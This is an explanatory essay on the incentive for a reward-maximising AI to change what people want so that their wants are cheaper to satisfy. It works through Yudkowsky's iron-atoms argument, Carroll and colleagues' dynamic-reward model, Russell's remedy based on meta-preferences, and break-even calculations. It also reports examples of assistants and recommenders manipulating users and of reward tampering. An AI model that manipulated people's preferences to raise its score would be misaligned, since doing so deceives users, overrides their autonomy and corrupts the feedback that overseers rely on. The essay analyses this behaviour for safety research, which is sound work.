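# Would a welfare-maximising AI change what people want? The argument from wants that are cheap to satisfy

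## Wants, satisfaction and welfare: the terms needed

A person can be left with no unmet wants either by getting what they want or by having their wants changed to fit what they already have. Thrift and much of ancient ethics rely on the second way. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, it raises the worry that a machine meant to satisfy human wants might do best by its own measure if it changed the wants and left the world much as it was.

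The idea of satisfying people by reducing their desires is old. In *On the Renown which my Writings will Bring you*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, Seneca quotes Epicurus's advice to Idomeneus, a minister of state, on how to make a man called Pythocles rich: "do not add to his store of money, but subtract from his desires." Epicurus is here advising one man to change another's desires. Seneca adds that the rule applies equally to honours, pleasures and years of life.

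*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern case. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this request and order fast food. This could be an ordinary change of mind, but the assistant could also have caused it. Suppose its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

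### Wants and what satisfies them

A want, or preference (the two words are interchangeable here), is a standing disposition to favour some outcomes over others, so people have wants even while they sleep. Computer scientists often use a more demanding definition, in which a person's preferences rank whole futures and gambles over them. Under that definition, Alice's taste for chips is a very small part of her preferences.

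"Satisfaction" can mean a feeling or the fact that a person got what they wanted. Philosophers who base theories of welfare on desire usually mean the fact. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the standard view that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. If a woman wants her brother to recover and he recovers overnight, her want is satisfied before she hears about it. An AI system often can't tell whether the desired state of affairs has occurred and must rely on outward signs such as a rating, a click or the absence of a complaint.

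A person's wants can also conflict over time. Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but becomes strongly averse to the idea as the day approaches. Jumping would satisfy the desire he had at 35 and frustrate the one he has at 40, and measuring satisfaction more carefully cannot settle which desire should take priority.

An induced want is one that a person has because another agent acted to produce it, such as Alice's comfort with fast food once the assistant has soothed her. A second-order want is a want about one's own wants, such as the want not to become addicted to something. When people come to want only what they can get, philosophers call their wants adaptive preferences.

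### What an optimiser does

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on its objective, the quantity it is meant to maximise. Examples include a route planner that looks for the shortest drive and a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them.

Suppose that an assistant suggests one dinner to Alice each evening and that she rates the result from 0 to 10. The state, s, is everything relevant about the situation: the hour, her budget, the contents of the fridge. The action, a, is the suggestion. The reward function, R, takes the state before, the action and the state after, and returns a number, in this case her rating. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state the assistant might find itself in. The horizon, H, is the number of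 future steps whose scores count, and the objective is the total over those steps:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

The outcome of a dinner is uncertain, so the optimiser looks for the policy with the highest expected total, which is the average total over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only tonight's rating matters if H = 1, but with H = 30 the assistant can accept a bad rating tonight if it leads to better ones for the rest of the month.

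The textbook version has a single reward function, R, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for the person's state of mind at a given time. This includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would judge what happens. Alice might give a burger 2 out of 10 when she is worried about her heart, and 9 once she has been reassured. In this model, each action helps determine both the next state of the world and the next θ. The assistant's messages can therefore change how Alice judges dinners, just as its orders change what she is served, and an optimiser treats both changes alike, as consequences of its actions.

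### Three accounts of welfare

Satisfying people's wants may or may not be the same as making their lives go well. In philosophy, welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A welfare function is the rule an AI uses to score this, for one person or for a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three standard families, which differ in how much a change in wants can affect the score.

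Hedonism is the view that a person's welfare depends only on their pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued each experience by its intensity and duration. For a hedonist, changing what someone wants raises their welfare only if it makes them feel better. Alice's welfare rises if she stops fretting about her diet and so feels better, but it stays the same if she trades one want for another and feels exactly as before.

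Desire theories count the fulfilment of a person's desires as good for her and their frustration as bad, usually giving stronger desires more weight. If welfare is the sum of these fulfilments and frustrations over a life, an AI could raise it directly by removing a frustrated desire or adding one that the world already fulfils. Other versions base welfare on which whole life the person most wants to lead, or on what she would want if she knew all the facts. Under those versions, changing her wants could raise her welfare only if it changed her preferences about her whole life or what she would want if fully informed.

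Objective list theories name certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better whether or not the person cares about them. On these theories, changing what someone wants does not in itself improve their life, though it may do so indirectly, for example if a person who becomes more curious goes on to learn more. On a hybrid account, the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire, so getting a lonely man to value the one friend he has would increase his welfare.

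### Why designers reach for preferences

Anyone who bases a machine's objective on a list of goods must first write the list. Critics usually call such theories élitist because they declare things good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A theory based on pleasure needs no list, but pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. Economists met this difficulty long before AI researchers did. In 1920, A.C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and proposed to assess them indirectly, through desires that money could measure. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Heathwood quotes one of them, John Harsanyi, on the principle of "preference autonomy": in judging what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his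 own preferences."

A machine that serves people's preferences appeals to designers because it does not need their opinions about how to live. Preferences are also easier to program than something as vague as "human values". If a preference ordering obeys certain axioms of consistency, it can be written as a single number for each outcome, and a machine can maximise that number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against this "preferentist" approach but finds that it dominates both the theory and the practice of alignment. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People say which of several answers they prefer, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well on it.

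The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the "machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

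Russell means these principles to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that outside the laboratory, designers are very unlikely to specify the objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will resist correction. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to watch them, defer to them, and let them switch it off. Its evidence about what they want is their "behaviour", which *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) defines broadly to include choices, commands, requests, inaction and the social structures people have built.

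The first principle does not specify which preferences count when a person's preferences change over time, and Russell recognises this. In the same essay, he notes that preferences change with experience and asks whether the machine should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He adds that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings and gradually mould their preferences to make them "easier to satisfy." He offers no solution in that essay.

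### Changing a want, and three things it resembles

Moulding a preference is easy to confuse with other ways a score can fail to match a person's real situation. The example of Alice and her assistant helps distinguish them. In the original story, the assistant changes what Alice wants. She then wants the burger and gets it, and her high rating accurately reflects what she now thinks.

Suppose instead that the assistant finds the file where the app stores Alice's ratings and writes a 10 in every row. This is tampering with the score, and it changes neither her wants nor her dinner. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward a system observes from the reward its designers intended, and describes two ways a system can make them differ. It can interfere with the reward function, by changing either the program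 that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program. It can also interfere with the information the function receives about the world. In the paper's running example, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the agent rewrote the program so that rocks earned points too, its observed reward would rise but the intended reward would not.

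Not everyone uses "tampering" this narrowly. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to collect more "likes". They would count this as tampering if the algorithm's intended task is to serve useful content, because the user who gives the likes is part of the process that generates the reward. In this broader sense, much want-changing is tampering with a human component. The narrower sense, in which tampering leaves the person's wants unchanged, is more helpful for the question of what people come to want.

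Deception about whether a want is met is different again. If the assistant tells Alice that her fried chicken is a low-fat substitute, she still wants to eat well and wrongly believes that she is doing so. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is an extreme case. It would give you, for the rest of your life, the perfect illusion of (say) writing a great novel. You would still want to write one, but you would never have done it. A hedonist rule would rate the illusion as highly as the real achievement. A desire-based rule would not, because the novel does not exist. The assistant could also use lies to change wants. If it persuaded Alice that vegetables were bad for her heart, it would be both deceiving her and changing what she wants.

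That leaves preference learning, in which the machine's estimate changes and the person's wants need not. In the set-up that Russell favours, the assistance game, the machine begins with a range of guesses about what the human wants, each with a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches what she does. It needs some assumption about how choices relate to wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the commonest one, Boltzmann rationality, by which the probability that a person makes a choice c is proportional to

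exp(β × expected utility of c)

where utility is the number that stands for how much she wants the outcome, and β says how reliably she picks what she wants most. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. If Alice picks soup over a burger nine times in ten, and β is 1, the machine infers that soup is worth about 2.2 units more to her (the natural logarithm of 9).

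If the proportions reverse a month later and Alice picks the burger nine times in ten, the same formula puts the burger ahead by the same 2.2 units. The result is the same whether the first month was a fluke, Alice changed her mind on her own, or the assistant spent the month in between persuading her to switch.

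## The argument, premise by premise

An assistant that talks Alice into wanting burgers is a mild example of an AI raising its score by changing what people want. A more extreme example comes from *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

### The iron atoms

The philosopher Toby Ord had asked Yudkowsky whether, on his view, "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky thought not, and used an imaginary machine to explain why. Suppose a programmer tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want". (Nobody can really build a goal system out of an English sentence, he warns.) Suppose too that the attempt goes fairly well, so that the AI doesn't simply fill the universe with paperclips. It scores four possible states of the world like this:

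| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

Each score looks sensible on its own. The AI gets nothing for producing things the programmer doesn't want, and more for meeting a strong want than a weak one. The problem arises when the AI can choose what the programmer wants.

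The programmer begins with a weak want for X, which is hard to obtain. If the AI leaves him as he is and finds 20 units of X, it scores 20. Making 30 units of Y scores nothing, because he doesn't want Y. Making him want Y also scores nothing if the world contains only X. Doing both scores 60, so the AI alters the programmer and then makes a lot of Y. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. He says this "destroys the world", presumably because the AI wouldn't stop at 30 units.

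He doesn't state a rule for the scores, but they fit the quantity of the wanted thing multiplied by the strength of the want, with a weak want counted as 1 and a strong one as 2. Under that rule, 30 units of Y would score 30 if the programmer wanted Y only weakly, so only 10 of the 40 extra points come from Y being more plentiful. The other 30 come from the stronger want. The AI could also double its original score by making the programmer want X twice as much. A designer who stopped the AI from gaining by making wants easier to satisfy would still have to stop it from gaining by making them stronger.

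Yudkowsky argues that people don't judge the future this way. He illustrates the difference with two calculators, one of which treats whatever it outputs as the right answer. If people did think like the AI, he writes, they would say "Go ahead and modify us to strongly want something cheap!" Some commenters on the post had doubts. One asked whether people who study ascetic philosophies are doing just that, and whether anyone would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another wouldn't have minded being "blissed out by iron atoms". The pill is a fair counterexample to the claim that people never welcome wants that are easier to satisfy. But someone who takes it probably already wants to be healthy, and the new taste helps, whereas the programmer had no such reason to start wanting iron.

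### The six premises

The iron-atoms story depends on several assumptions, which are easier to examine separately:

1. The objective scores each outcome by the wants people have when the outcome occurs.
2. The AI can change those wants.
3. At least one want that the AI could produce is cheaper to satisfy than the want it would replace.
4. The saving exceeds the cost of making the change.
5. Nothing else in the objective counts against the change.
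6. The system searches well enough to find this option.

The conclusion is that the AI will change what people want. A want is "cheaper" to satisfy if the same resources earn a higher score. The "saving" is the increase in score, and the "cost" is the score the AI gives up to make the change, for example by spending a month on persuasion instead of cooking.

Let K be the highest total the AI can reach while leaving wants to develop as they would have without it. Premise 2 gives it the option of producing a cheaper want. By premise 1, the objective will judge the results by that new want, so by premise 3 the AI can raise its total to K + S, where S is the saving. Making the change costs C, and premise 5 rules out any further deduction. The total is then

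K + S − C

which is greater than K, because premise 4 makes S larger than C. No plan that leaves wants alone can total more than K, so every best plan changes them. Premise 6 turns this fact about the objective into a prediction about behaviour. In the iron-atoms case, K is 20, S is 40 and C is close to zero.

The six premises don't imply that the change is bad for anyone. An AI that got a miserable gambler to enjoy country walks could satisfy all of them.

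Dropping premise 1 removes the reward for iron. If the AI must judge everything by the programmer's original want for X, a world full of iron scores 0 even if he has come to love iron. The AI might still change him for another reason, such as to make him a keener miner of X, but no longer because iron is easy to get.

Without premise 2, the AI can't reach the last row of the table, and finding X is the best it can do. Nobody can build a useful assistant that has no effect on wants. Russell (2019) observes in *Human Compatible* that every experience a person has modifies their preferences, and that machines modify people's experiences. But the argument requires the AI to be able to steer people's wants as well as influence them. An AI that shifted wants at random would gain nothing on average unless most of the shifts happened to make them easier to satisfy.

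Premise 3 could fail because people are harder to change than the programmer in the story. An assistant that can only send messages might get Alice to worry less about her diet, but it is hard to imagine a message that would make her long for iron. The premise could also fail because someone's wants are already as easy to satisfy as they can be. Pythocles has few desires left to remove once Epicurus's advice has worked on him.

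As for premise 4, suppose persuading the programmer takes so long that the AI then has time to make only 8 units of Y. He wants them strongly, so they score 16, but the AI would have done better to look for X. If it had time to make 12 units, it would score 24, and persuading him would be the better choice.

Premise 5 is stricter than it needs to be. The argument still works if the objective deducts points for changing wants, as long as the deduction is smaller than the gain. If the objective deducts 30 points for altering the programmer, for example, the iron plan still scores 30, against 20 for leaving him alone. Only a deduction of more than 40 would change the AI's choice. To block the argument, a richer account of welfare would have to justify a deduction that large, for instance by giving enough weight to the programmer's second-order want not to be reprogrammed.

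If premise 6 is false, the iron plan still has the highest score, but the system never finds it. The system may consider only ways of obtaining X, or its training horizon may be too short. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a kind of influence takes N steps, a system whose horizon is shorter than N can't carry it out during training. Trial and error counts as search, so the system can find the plan without deliberately scheming if some of its trials happen to change what people want.

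Designers settle premises 1 and 5 when they write the objective. The other four depend partly on the system's abilities, and greater ability tends to make them true. A more capable AI can produce a wider range of wants with fewer resources, and is more likely to notice that doing so serves its objective. If the argument is right, a design that is safe only because the system is weak will become unsafe as the system improves.

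### Three repairs that Yudkowsky rejects

Yudkowsky considers three ways to patch the AI and dismisses each in a sentence. The first caps the score, or makes the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. He answers that an AI maximising its expected score would still gain by making the programmer want something it could almost certainly supply.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the ceiling is 20, and the AI has a 90% chance of finding enough X to reach it and a 99.9% chance of making enough iron. Leaving the programmer alone is worth 18 points on average, while making him want iron instead is worth 19.98. The gain has fallen from 40 points to just under 2, so the AI would do better to leave him alone if converting him used resources that could earn even 2 points elsewhere, or carried a deduction of that size. But an AI close to its ceiling may have spare resources that can't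 earn it points any other way, and it would give up almost nothing by using them to convert him. The objection is therefore strong against a system that can alter people that easily, though a ceiling might be enough with a weaker one.

The second repair forbids the AI to modify the programmer. Yudkowsky replies that the AI then couldn't talk to him, since talking to people modifies them. This reply defeats a literal ban, and Russell likewise calls it "completely impossible" to treat human preferences as untouchable. Carroll and colleagues examined a more careful version, in which the AI maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction, provided people's wants develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. In most of their examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy. But the examples are tiny worlds designed to bring out conflicts between past and future wants, so they are weak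 evidence of how often a real assistant would be stuck.

The objection also has a gap. An AI that answers the programmer's questions will change him a little, but it need not choose its answers in order to change him. A ban on choosing answers for that purpose would still let it talk to him. Such a ban may be very hard to build into a system, but the fact that conversation changes people doesn't show that it can't be done.

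The third repair bans particular ways of modifying the programmer. Yudkowsky predicts that the AI would look for loopholes and indirect methods, with superhuman skill. The AI could still use any method not on the list, so a ban works by making the change harder. It succeeds if the easiest remaining method would take more resources than the change would save. That might well be true for a shopping assistant, but a superintelligence would probably find methods that nobody had thought to ban.

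A list of methods may also fail to separate good changes from bad ones. In the comments, Yudkowsky gave learning a new fact as an example of a change he approved of, and being drugged as one he didn't. Another commenter objected that he would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only new facts. Yudkowsky replied that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust others to tell him the truth.

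Yudkowsky concludes that people generally can't patch a flawed design for a friendly AI. Three failed patches are weak support for this, especially since none of them changes premise 1. A ceiling reduces the gain from changing wants, a ban on modification denies premise 2, and a list of banned methods makes wants harder to change. Two commenters targeted premise 1 instead. One suggested holding the programmer's want fixed and crediting the AI only for changes in the quantity of goods. The other wanted to define human values by things that happened before the AI started running, and complained that Yudkowsky had declared an easily fixed problem unfixable. Either proposal would remove the AI's reward for making the programmer want iron, but would also tie the AI to wants that people might later have good reason to abandon.

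### Russell's version and his remedy

Russell makes the same argument about the much simpler algorithms that social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The companies typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell argues that changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable achieves this better than showing them things they already like, because the algorithm can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He also counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which is a large claim to base on an account of what increases click-through.

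The example also supports Yudkowsky's case against ceilings. No click rate can exceed 100%, so the score has a ceiling. It also ignores how strongly the user wants something, because an eager click counts the same as an idle one. All the gain in the score comes from greater certainty about what the user will click.

Later in the book, Russell gives the general reason, which he repeated in his 2022 essay, that a machine can make preferences easier to satisfy by modifying them. He also distinguishes between changing a preference and updating one, which the iron-atoms story does not. Russell put off trying durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, so that he could say in the book that he didn't know whether he would like it. If a robot served him some and he loved it, he would have learned something about his own preferences, which is an update. A preference change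 happens without evidence about what one already preferred, and in extreme cases it might come from drugs or brain surgery. If a robot were rewarded only for whether its owner's present wants were satisfied, it would earn the same reward for helping him discover a pleasure that is easy to provide as for drugging him into one.

Russell sees no obvious rational basis for agreeing to a preference change, as opposed to an update. Suppose Harriet, the human in his examples, prefers A to B and knows that an experience would make her prefer B to A. She has no obvious reason to undergo it, because she would then choose B, which she doesn't want now. An AI therefore couldn't expect her to consent to a new want just because it would be easier to satisfy.

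He keeps premise 1 because he wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people, so that they can adapt as moral standards change. A machine fixed on the preferences of second-century Rome would still be putting on gladiatorial games. As "one possible solution" to the problem, he suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. If the objective gave these enough weight, premise 5 would be false.

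Russell deliberately refers to processes that change preferences rather than to particular changes. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, Russell thinks she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But people may expect travelling widely, arguing with people from other moral traditions or spending time alone in thought to improve their preferences, without knowing in advance what the new preferences will be. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral", though he admits that some people will dispute this. Few people expect hitting themselves on the head to improve their preferences, so neutrality alone isn't enough.

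But meta-preferences are preferences too, and the AI may be able to change them. Suppose its objective scores each process by the meta-preferences Alice has at the time. The AI could first persuade her that soothing messages are a good way to change one's mind, and then soothe her. To prevent this, the designer would have to protect some of her meta-preferences from the AI's influence, and so give up premise 1 at least for those. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, written after the book, still lists the incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy as an unsolved practical problem.

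*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences. On its account, even a common alternative relies on them. That alternative is to serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, under no pressure and had enough time to think, and the paper counts those conditions as meta-preferences themselves. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender system that learned users' meta-preferences could serve them better while respecting their autonomy.

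The most recent version, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), uses meta-preferences to restrict which policies a system may follow. The restrictions might limit how far the system can shift someone's preferences or beliefs, or stop it from creating conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values. This is stronger than including meta-preferences in the score. The programmer's 30-point deduction failed because the AI could gain 40 points by altering him, but a strict limit would apply however many points the AI could gain. However, a system that learned the limit from the behaviour of people it had already influenced might learn one that favoured it.

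### From thought experiment to training method

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, credit the worry to earlier work, including Russell's book. Their most important addition is to show that premise 1 approximately describes objectives already in use. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning adds up clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, after everything the system has already shown her. They suggest that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback works in a similar way. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by flattering the reader or changing her mind before she judges it.

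They also state the argument's conclusion precisely. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes people's wants develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. It isn't enough for one best policy to change wants, because another policy might be equally good and leave them alone. Premises 1 to 5 meet this test because they imply that any policy that leaves wants alone scores below the best.

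They then use their model of changing reward functions to compare eight objectives, including several that people might propose as remedies. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that the AI does nothing in many situations. This is better evidence that the problem is hard to fix than Yudkowsky's three rejected patches, although a ninth objective might still work.

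Carroll and colleagues are also more willing than Yudkowsky to accept that the influence could be good. They show that changing the story about what the numbers in an example represent, while keeping the numbers the same, can make the AI's influence seem welcome. A tutor or therapy chatbot may be worth having mainly because it changes people.

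## When changing a want beats supplying it

The AI in the iron-atoms story used almost no resources to alter the programmer, so it easily saved more than it used, as premise 4 requires. But persuading a real person takes time. When Alice's assistant spends an evening talking her out of her diet, it loses the points it could have earned by suggesting a dinner she already likes. It recovers that loss only if enough evenings remain afterwards.

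### The break-even point

Suppose the assistant earns v points per step by supplying Alice's existing want and would earn v′ per step by supplying a new one. Changing the want takes k steps, which yield nothing, and costs a further c points once. If the assistant leaves her alone for the whole horizon of H steps, it earns Hv. If it changes her first, it earns v′ on each of the remaining H − k steps, minus c. The change pays when

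(H − k)v′ − c > Hv

Suppose Alice gives 2 out of 10 to the healthy dinners she can afford, and would give 10 to burgers if she stopped worrying about her heart. Persuading her to stop worrying takes three evenings, on which she is too annoyed to give any points. The assistant also loses another 20 points, perhaps because she complains to the company that runs it.

| Horizon (evenings) | Leave Alice alone | Change her first |
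|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −20 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 250 |

The assistant does better by changing her than by leaving her alone over seven evenings, but not over six. Changing her loses the 6 points it would have scored on the first three evenings plus the 20, a total of 26 however long the horizon is. It gains 8 points for every evening after the third, which adds up to 24 after six evenings and 32 after seven.

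When v′ is larger than v, the condition can be rearranged to give the break-even horizon directly:

H > (kv′ + c) / (v′ − v)

The break-even point here is 50/8, or 6.25 evenings. Doubling the one-off cost to 40 raises it only to 8.75. The gap between the two wants matters much more. If Alice would rate burgers 3 instead of 10, the assistant would need 30 evenings to come out ahead.

Persuasion can also fail. If it works half the time, and the assistant goes back to healthy dinners when it fails, the expected saving falls to 4 points an evening and the change yields a net gain, on average, from the tenth evening.

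In an example that Carroll and colleagues base on the cooking game Overcooked, a robot helps a human player whose possible wants differ only slightly in the points they can earn. Each finished soup is worth 25 points, and the player gets up to one more point for each delivery of a kind she enjoys. A soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys only carrying onions can get 28 points per soup, against 26 for one who enjoys only carrying plates. Doing a job makes her like it more, and each onion she delivers moves her taste halfway towards onions. The robot can raise its score by blocking the plates until she starts carrying onions.

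If the blocking delayed the pair by the time they need to make one soup, the robot would need enough time to make at least 15 soups to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues assume that speed doesn't affect the score, so the blocking barely lowers it.

### A model in which wants can change

The break-even formula covers only one change, with fixed yields. Carroll and colleagues call their more general model the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible states of mind θ, the AI's possible actions, the reward functions R_θ (one for each θ), and a transition function that gives the probability of each combination of next state of the world and next θ.

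A programmer could instead treat Alice's state of mind as part of the state of the world and go back to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues answer that this hides a decision about which of her states of mind should be used to score each dinner. The obvious choice is her state of mind that evening, though she may have had firm views about the dinner the week before. A DR-MDP leaves the decision open, so the designer has to make it explicitly.

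Real-time scoring is the choice that matches premise 1. It adds up

R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for t = 0, 1, … , H − 1

where θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t. Because θₜ is her state of mind before the action at step t has affected her, the old want always judges the first step of any persuasion. The new want judges only what comes later, so a change has to earn its reward in the future.

The same model gives a formal version of an influence incentive. Let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing, and let π* be any policy that is best under the chosen objective. The objective creates an influence incentive if, for every such π*,

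P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Each side gives the probabilities of the different ways a person's wants could develop under that policy. The do-nothing baseline on the right accounts for how people change anyway. This baseline isn't always easy to identify. For a news feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

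This definition includes side effects. If an objective rewarded an AI only for acting unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour happened to change people's wants, the objective would create an influence incentive even though the AI gained nothing from the change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a narrower definition, which requires that the AI can affect its score through the change in the person. The argument from wants that are easy to satisfy depends on this narrower kind of incentive, because in that argument the AI gains from the new want itself.

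### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the DR-MDP paper concerns a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind. The marks he gives depend on which state he is in:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
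|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob would want the AI never to show him this material, even if he had already become a believer, whereas the converted Bob would want the AI always to show it to him, even if he had stopped believing.

Under real-time scoring, the AI loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because the original Bob judges it, and gains 100 for each later one, because the converted Bob judges those. Over two steps, the AI scores 0 if it influences Bob and 20 if it does nothing. Over three steps, it scores 100 if it influences him and 30 if it does nothing, and the gap widens with each further step. The break-even formula, with v = 10, v′ = 100, k = 1 and c = 100, gives a threshold of about 2.2 steps.

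The calculation doesn't depend on conspiracy theories being bad for Bob. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and has an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She hates the first nudge but wants more once she is energised. Over any horizon longer than two steps, real-time scoring favours nudging her, just as it favours converting Bob.

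A critic might say that 100 points is far too small a penalty for turning Bob into someone he would despise. If he set it at 1,000, the AI would need 13 steps to achieve a net gain instead of three. To protect himself over every horizon, he would have to raise the penalty as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob can adjust his marks to outweigh those of his converted self, the converted Bob should be able to do the same, and the two would keep adjusting their marks to outweigh each other's. This is a good reason not to rely on Bob's own marks to protect him. A designer could still refuse to let the converted Bob adjust his marks at all, but that would mean giving up premise 1.

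Real-time scoring can even favour a change that no version of the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, the original self gives the AI 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for interfering, while the altered self gives 25 and 20, so both prefer the AI to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15 points. Interfering twice and then stopping earns 45 (0 + 20 + 25), because the altered self gives higher marks for both actions.

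Adding up the marks this way assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Someone who accepts this might think the altered self is better off. Carroll and colleagues would respect the verdict both selves agree on.

### What a long enough horizon does

Bob's conversion pays after only three steps because the numbers in his example are so large. Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that much smaller gains would eventually have the same effect. It compares long-run averages. For a given policy, let r̄ be the average real-time score per step as the number of steps, h, grows without limit:

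r̄ = lim (h → ∞) of (total real-time score over h steps) / h

Suppose that some policy, starting just after the change in wants, has a higher long-run average than every policy that never makes the change. In symbols, for some fixed positive number ε,

r̄(after the change) − max r̄(never changing) > ε

The theorem says that real-time scoring then creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long horizon.

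The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to a state where the AI can change the person's want, makes the change, and then follows the higher-scoring policy. The route takes a fixed number of steps and can lose only a fixed number of points. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. Once the horizon is long enough, the policy's average score per step is more than ε higher than that of any policy that leaves the want alone, so none of those policies can be best.

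The result depends on strong assumptions. There are only two reward functions, the original and the new one. Every action has one certain outcome. Once the person has changed, nothing can change them back. The sets of states and actions are finite, and the AI must be able to reach a state in which it can make the change.

These assumptions are sufficient for the result, but not all are necessary. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he changes back when the AI stops, but the AI still gains by converting him because it can keep him converted. The assumption of certainty may matter more. If a failed attempt made Alice delete the app, the assistant would lose every future point, and that loss would grow with the horizon just as the gain from changing her does. If she already gave healthy dinners 7 points and would give burgers 10, a 30% chance of losing her for good would reduce the expected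 score after an attempt to 7 per evening, so the assistant would never make up for any points it lost by trying, however long the horizon.

The theorem also gives no figure for "sufficiently long". If the new want in Alice's case were worth 2.01 points an evening instead of 2, and the other figures stayed the same, the assistant would break even after 2,603 evenings, or about seven years.

If changing the person and leaving them alone have equal long-run averages, lengthening the horizon may never settle which is better. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which changing the person earns 1 point at every step, while leaving them alone earns almost nothing at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Changing the person is best whenever the horizon is an odd number of steps, and leaving them alone is best whenever it is even.

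### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Shortening the horizon is the obvious remedy if a long one makes changing a want worthwhile, but researchers disagreed about whether it would work. Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three separate effects of the horizon. It limits which kinds of influence the system can carry out, and it determines whether the benefits of influence have time to outweigh the initial losses. A short horizon also leaves any later harm out of the system's calculations.

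One of their worked examples includes all three. The AI must choose at the start whether to influence someone, and can't change course later. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by one each step and eventually becoming negative. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't complete the influence. With two to five steps it can, but it would earn less in total than by doing nothing. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to 15 steps. From 16 steps onwards, the later rewards have fallen so far that doing nothing is best again. A designer who tested only horizons of five and 20 steps would miss the range where the AI chooses influence.

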